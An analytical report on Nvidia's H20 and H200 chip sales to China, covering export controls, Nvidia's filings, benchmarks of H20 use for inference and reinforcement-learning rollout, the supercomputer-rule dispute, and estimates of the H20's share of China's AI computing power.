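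Another agency endorsed efficiency standards for chips in new and renovated data centres, based on computing power per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would do badly on both if the standards favour more computing power. At 8 bits, it delivers about 0.7 TFLOPS per watt, compared with 2.8 for the H100, and an eighth of the H100's computing power per unit of memory bandwidth. Nvidia listed the standards as a risk to any return to China, not as a reason for the lost H20 orders.

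Kress gave two reasons for the missing orders, geopolitics and "the increasingly competitive market in China". The two are hard to separate, because official pressure to buy domestic chips also helps domestic competitors, but politics probably mattered more. Demand had been strong a few months earlier, and the H20 had not changed. Chinese chips had improved and become easier to get, but probably not by enough to explain a fall from billions of dollars a quarter to $50 million. What happened to the much faster H200 also suggests that politics was the main reason.

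### The H200

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and granted Nvidia a licence for small amounts in February. Every chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, which made it subject to a 25% import tariff. The government could collect its share through this tariff instead of the informal arrangement it had sought for the H20. Nvidia later reported that it had not been able to pass any of this cost on to customers.

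The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power, so weak performance can't explain its low sales in China. Nvidia reported in its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that the company could not sell all the chips it had licences for. It took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and commitments. Shipments had begun by then but made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion.

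Sales then picked up briefly. On 17 November 2026, Kress, the new interim chief executive, reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia didn't say how much of this came from the H200, but probably nearly all of it did. Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, came closest to an explanation when he said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

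Two days before Kress spoke, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new rule, which took effect on 19 November and deals mainly with Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Data centres abroad now need a licence for such chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Neither change directly bars licensed shipments to China, so the rule doesn't by itself explain Nvidia's halt.

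The BIS (2026) announcement does not mention the H20. The chip remains below the 2023 computing thresholds, and the US government applied the April 2025 requirement to it through a notice to Nvidia. A control based only on those thresholds would therefore not cover an H20 in a data centre outside China.

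## What did Chinese companies do with the H20, and how much did it help them?

Chinese companies used the H20 mainly to run finished language models. In 2025 they also published methods for using it in reinforcement learning, where H20s generate text and faster chips use that text to train the model. There is little evidence that anyone relied on it for the initial training of a large model. The H20s sold in China provided roughly a tenth of the country's AI computing power but a much larger share of its memory bandwidth, so they helped a great deal with serving users and much less with initial training.

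### Running finished models

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, combined H20s with L40S cards. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits every layer of a mixture-of-experts model between two groups of chips. The H20s handle attention, which during decode consists mostly of reading stored conversations from memory. The L40S cards, which have slow memory but plenty of cheap computing power, run the experts. Several small batches move back and forth between the groups so neither has to wait for the other.

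Prices explain the pairing. Zhu and colleagues give them as multiples of the L20's price:

| Chip | Relative price | Bandwidth per unit of price (GB/s) | 16-bit speed per unit of price (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.85 | 2,214 | 80 |
| H800 | 5.28 | 650 | 187 |
| A800 | 2.26 | 902 | 138 |
| L40S | 1.08 | 800 | 335 |
| L20 | 1.00 | 864 | 120 |

For the same money, H20s provide 3.4 times the bandwidth of H800s and less than half the computing power.

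ByteDance tested the system on three models of 132 to 317 billion parameters, using requests from its own production traffic. Per unit of cost, the system generated up to 3.24 times as many tokens as the open-source serving software vLLM did on H20s alone, and up to 1.86 times as many as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Better software probably accounts for much of this, because the same design achieved up to 1.90 times the throughput of TensorRT-LLM on a cluster with only one type of chip. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many H20s they used. The L40S has a TPP of about 5,800, so a company in China couldn't freely buy more after 2023. The L20, a related chip that could be sold there legally, offers about a third as much computing power for the money as the L40S.

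Tencent documented its use of the H20 in instructions to developers. For Hunyuan-Large, a 389-billion-parameter model from November 2024, the instructions copied on Ecosyste.ms call for 16 H800s or 16 H20s to serve it at 16-bit precision. Tencent's 2026 model card on Hugging Face recommends the H20-3e, the version with 141 GB of memory, for serving the 295-billion-parameter Hy3 on eight chips. At two bytes per parameter, Hy3's weights take up 590 GB. Eight ordinary H20s would have 178 GB left for conversations, and eight H20-3es would have about 540 GB.

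Ant Group's 16-chip DeepSeek service is the best-documented deployment. Smaller users bought the chip too. Liu, who works at the insurance group Taikang, modelled a production cluster of 16 H20s running DeepSeek-V3.2. In tests, its chips reached 81% of their rated memory bandwidth and 89% of their rated 8-bit speed.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training process makes successful behaviour more likely. Each round has three stages:

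1. **Rollout:** the model writes many attempts. This is inference, and for long answers it is mostly decode.
2. **Reward:** a program or another model scores the attempts.
3. **Update:** training chips adjust the parameters and send the new version back to the chips doing the rollout.

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips can be used for rollout, the stage when the model generates attempts at tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300s, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generating attempts for each one updating the model. A company can therefore do much of this training on chips that are poor at conventional training.

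*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Ant Group and two universities, compared three clusters of about the same cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems. On the mixed cluster, their system generated answers on the H20s and updated the models on the H800s. It trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as existing systems using one type of chip on the same budget.

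For the same money, H20s generated 2.72 times as many tokens as H800s at rollout, while H800s processed 3.12 times as many as H20s in updates. These figures assume that an H800 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20, a ratio taken from ByteDance's relative prices, which Yan and colleagues treat as dollars per hour. Chip for chip, the H20 generated about 95% as many tokens as the H800 but processed only about 11% as many in updates. The chips' peak speeds would suggest 15%. Yan and colleagues found that spreading updates over many H20s wasted some of their capacity.

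Alibaba's results were less favourable to the H20. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. On maths tasks with few steps and long reasoning, the H20s took 49–79% of the H800s' time. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, prefill mattered more because the model had to keep reading new input, and the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

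Gao and colleagues then trained on a mixture of tasks, with 32 H800s always doing the updates. They tried three rollout clusters of equal cost:

- 208 H20s were the slowest.
- 72 H800s were faster.
- 64 H800s with 24 H20s were the fastest. Training steps took 1.30 to 1.68 times as long with H20s alone.

For such work, the H20 is useful alongside faster chips but is a poor replacement for them. Alibaba also used RollArt for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model for Qoder, its programming product. Five GPUs generated output for every one that updated the model. Gao and colleagues don't name the type of GPU, so this run isn't evidence of H20 use at that scale.

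### Did anyone use H20s for initial training?

Initial training, or pre-training, on trillions of tokens of text needs a lot of arithmetic, which is the H20's weakness.

Some analysts believe that Tencent pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. The main evidence is in Tencent's instructions, where the company says it tested fine-tuning on the chip. It used at least 32 H20s to adjust the whole model, or eight for a less demanding method. But fine-tuning is a much smaller job that comes after pre-training, and Tencent doesn't say in the instructions which chips it used for pre-training.

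Tencent's public statements suggest that it trained the model on the H800. A year before the model's release, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips for "at least a couple more generations" of Hunyuan, according to a South China Morning Post report about its H800 stock. In May 2025 he said that training large language models "actually requires higher-end chips", according to TechPowerUp.

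Ant Group is a better candidate. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by Ant's Ling Team, describes pre-training a 290-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens with five types of chip, labelled A to E. Device E has 96 GB of memory, peaks at 147 TFLOPS and supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, so it is almost certainly the H20. However, the team lists it as the least available of the five, and it also cost the most per unit of computing power. Ant estimated that using weaker hardware cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens from 6.35 million to 5.08 million yuan. Most of that saving probably came from device A, which cost about half as much as device E for the same computing power.

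### Did large H20 clusters break the supercomputer rule?

The United States also restricts exports of much weaker chips to China if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power, or 100 petaflops at 64 bits, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

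The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, argued in April 2025 that Chinese buyers had probably exceeded this limit. It took the H20's 32-bit speed as 74 TFLOPS, so about 2,700 chips would reach the limit, and it estimated that they would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet. Reported H20 orders of $16 billion came to about 1.33 million chips, so the buyers would have needed almost 500 separate clusters to stay below the limit. IFP considered this unlikely because large connected clusters are more efficient.

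IFP used Tencent as its specific example. Pre-training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model required a reported 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months, depending on how much of their peak speed Tencent achieved. IFP thought it more likely that Tencent had used a larger cluster.

There are three problems with the argument:

- **The speed may be wrong.** The 74 TFLOPS figure is for TF32, a format that multiplies numbers at reduced precision. The H20's ordinary 32-bit speed is 44 TFLOPS, which raises the limit to about 4,500 chips and cuts Tencent's training time to between two and five months.
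- **Tencent may not have used H20s.** Its H800 stock is at least as plausible.
- **Serving doesn't require one large system.** Ant runs a very large model on pairs of eight-chip servers. It isn't obvious that a building full of such pairs counts as a single supercomputer.

With more than a million H20s in China, some cluster probably did exceed even 4,500 chips. The case against Tencent in particular is weak.

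The US government shared the general concern. IFP later added a note saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia's April 2025 filing was more cautious, saying the new licence requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was not a finding that any buyer had built one.

### What a million H20s are worth

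Much of the disagreement about the H20 comes from how people convert it into equivalent numbers of other chips. The table shows how many faster Hopper chips would equal a million H20s. The first three rows use specifications, and the last two use the speeds implied by Yan and colleagues' tests on small models.

| Measure | Equivalent of one million H20s |
|---|---|
| Peak computing speed | 150,000 H100s |
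| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 million H100s |
| Memory size | 1.2 million H100s |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | about 110,000 H800s |
| Rollout in reinforcement learning | about 950,000 H800s |

The $16 billion order had about as much computing power as 200,000 H100s. That is roughly equal to Colossus, the xAI data centre that was then the world's largest, with 200,000 GPUs. IFP described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, which is true of the number of chips.

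Estimates of the H20's share of Chinese AI computing are usually based on peak speed. By that measure, the 1.3 to 1.4 million H20s sold in China equal about 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, of which the H20 made up about a tenth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has two higher estimates of the total, one of about 2.7 million, which includes computing power rented from Western cloud companies, and one of about 2.8 million. Either would put the H20's share at about 7%.

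The H20 made up a larger share of the computing power that Chinese companies bought legally. Epoch AI estimates, based on chipmakers' sales to them, that these companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which the H20 made up nearly a fifth.

The H20's share of China's memory bandwidth was larger still. If all the other chips in Epoch's 2 million had the H100's ratio of bandwidth to computing power, H20s would have provided about 47% of China's bandwidth. The real share was probably lower, because older Nvidia chips such as the A800 have more bandwidth relative to their computing power than the H100.

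### How analysts and officials judged it

Critics of the sales focused on inference. Somala, writing for ChinaTalk, argued that inference now helps improve models as well as serve them, because reasoning models write training data for their successors, agents learn by acting, and automated researchers run experiments. Inference also works on small, scattered clusters, so it could use Chinese data centres that had stood idle since the 2023 rush to build models.

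Somala also argued that if China had one-fifteenth of the hardware but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference as the United States. This is the weakest part of the case. The efficiency figure is based on DeepSeek's R1 costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could adopt them too.

In July 2025, 20 security experts and former officials, including the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to oppose renewed H20 sales. They called the chip a powerful accelerator of China's most advanced AI work. The technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich also thinks it greatly strengthened Chinese AI. The documented uses best support a narrower claim by David Feith, another former official, who said in testimony published by the Hudson Institute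 that the H20's memory bandwidth makes it useful for deploying AI on a large scale.

The H20 was weak at pre-training and at processing long prompts, but in decode, the later H20 reached about 70% of the B300's speed for a single user. The officials who reopened sales were therefore only partly right to describe the chip as too weak to matter. President Trump called it "obsolete", as Brookings noted, and Lutnick said it was only Nvidia's fourth-best.

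Lutnick and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also argued for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software, which would leave Huawei with fewer customers. Their worry that developers would switch to Huawei has partly come true. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang had warned of such a move, the South China Morning Post reported. Huawei now claims more than four million developers for its software, compared with almost none three years earlier, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a strongly partisan account.

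It is much less clear that H20 sales could have prevented this, because by August 2025 Beijing was the main obstacle to those sales. Production, more than demand, also appears to limit Huawei. Epoch AI says high-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H20 sales mostly add to China's total computing power and take little business from Huawei. H20 sales might still have slowed the move to Huawei's software.

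### What China would have had without it

Huawei couldn't have replaced the H20 in 2024. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI. Since the 910B has about twice the H20's rated speed, Huawei's output equaled perhaps 400,000 H20s in computing power, and fewer in bandwidth.

Huawei's chips have improved since then. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that DeepSeek researchers found the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. By Epoch's measure, the newer Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100 and more than three times that of an H20. But supply remained limited. IFP estimated in 2025 that Huawei's stockpiled parts, including processor dies it had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies, were enough for only about a million 910Cs.

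Chinese companies can also pre-train large models without Nvidia. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes training China Telecom's models on up to 8,000 Ascend chips. The previous version was trained on 640 Nvidia A100s.

China got more raw computing power from other sources than from the H20. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is more than three times the total for all H20s, although its range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies could also have rented a lot of computing power abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025, before narrowing this down to what Chinese companies could use. Slightly more than 2% of that worldwide total would match the computing power of every H20 sold in China.

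Chinese labs kept releasing large models after H20 sales stopped, including DeepSeek's V4 and Tencent's Hy3 in 2026. In August 2025 Lau said that Tencent had enough chips for training and "many options" for inference (Li, 2025, *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*). The labs could therefore manage without new H20s for a year or more, but they already had a million or more, most of which are probably still running, and this evidence can't tell us how they would have done without those.

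The H20 may have helped Chinese companies build models mostly by freeing faster chips for training. Without it, they would have had to serve more of their users on H800s and A800s. At the speeds measured for DeepSeek models with many users, a million busy H20s do the decode work of roughly 300,000 H800s. At the speeds Yan and colleagues measured on small models, they do the work of about 950,000. Nvidia had shipped only hundreds of thousands of H800s and A800s to China before the 2023 rule, so even 300,000 would have been a large part of that stock.
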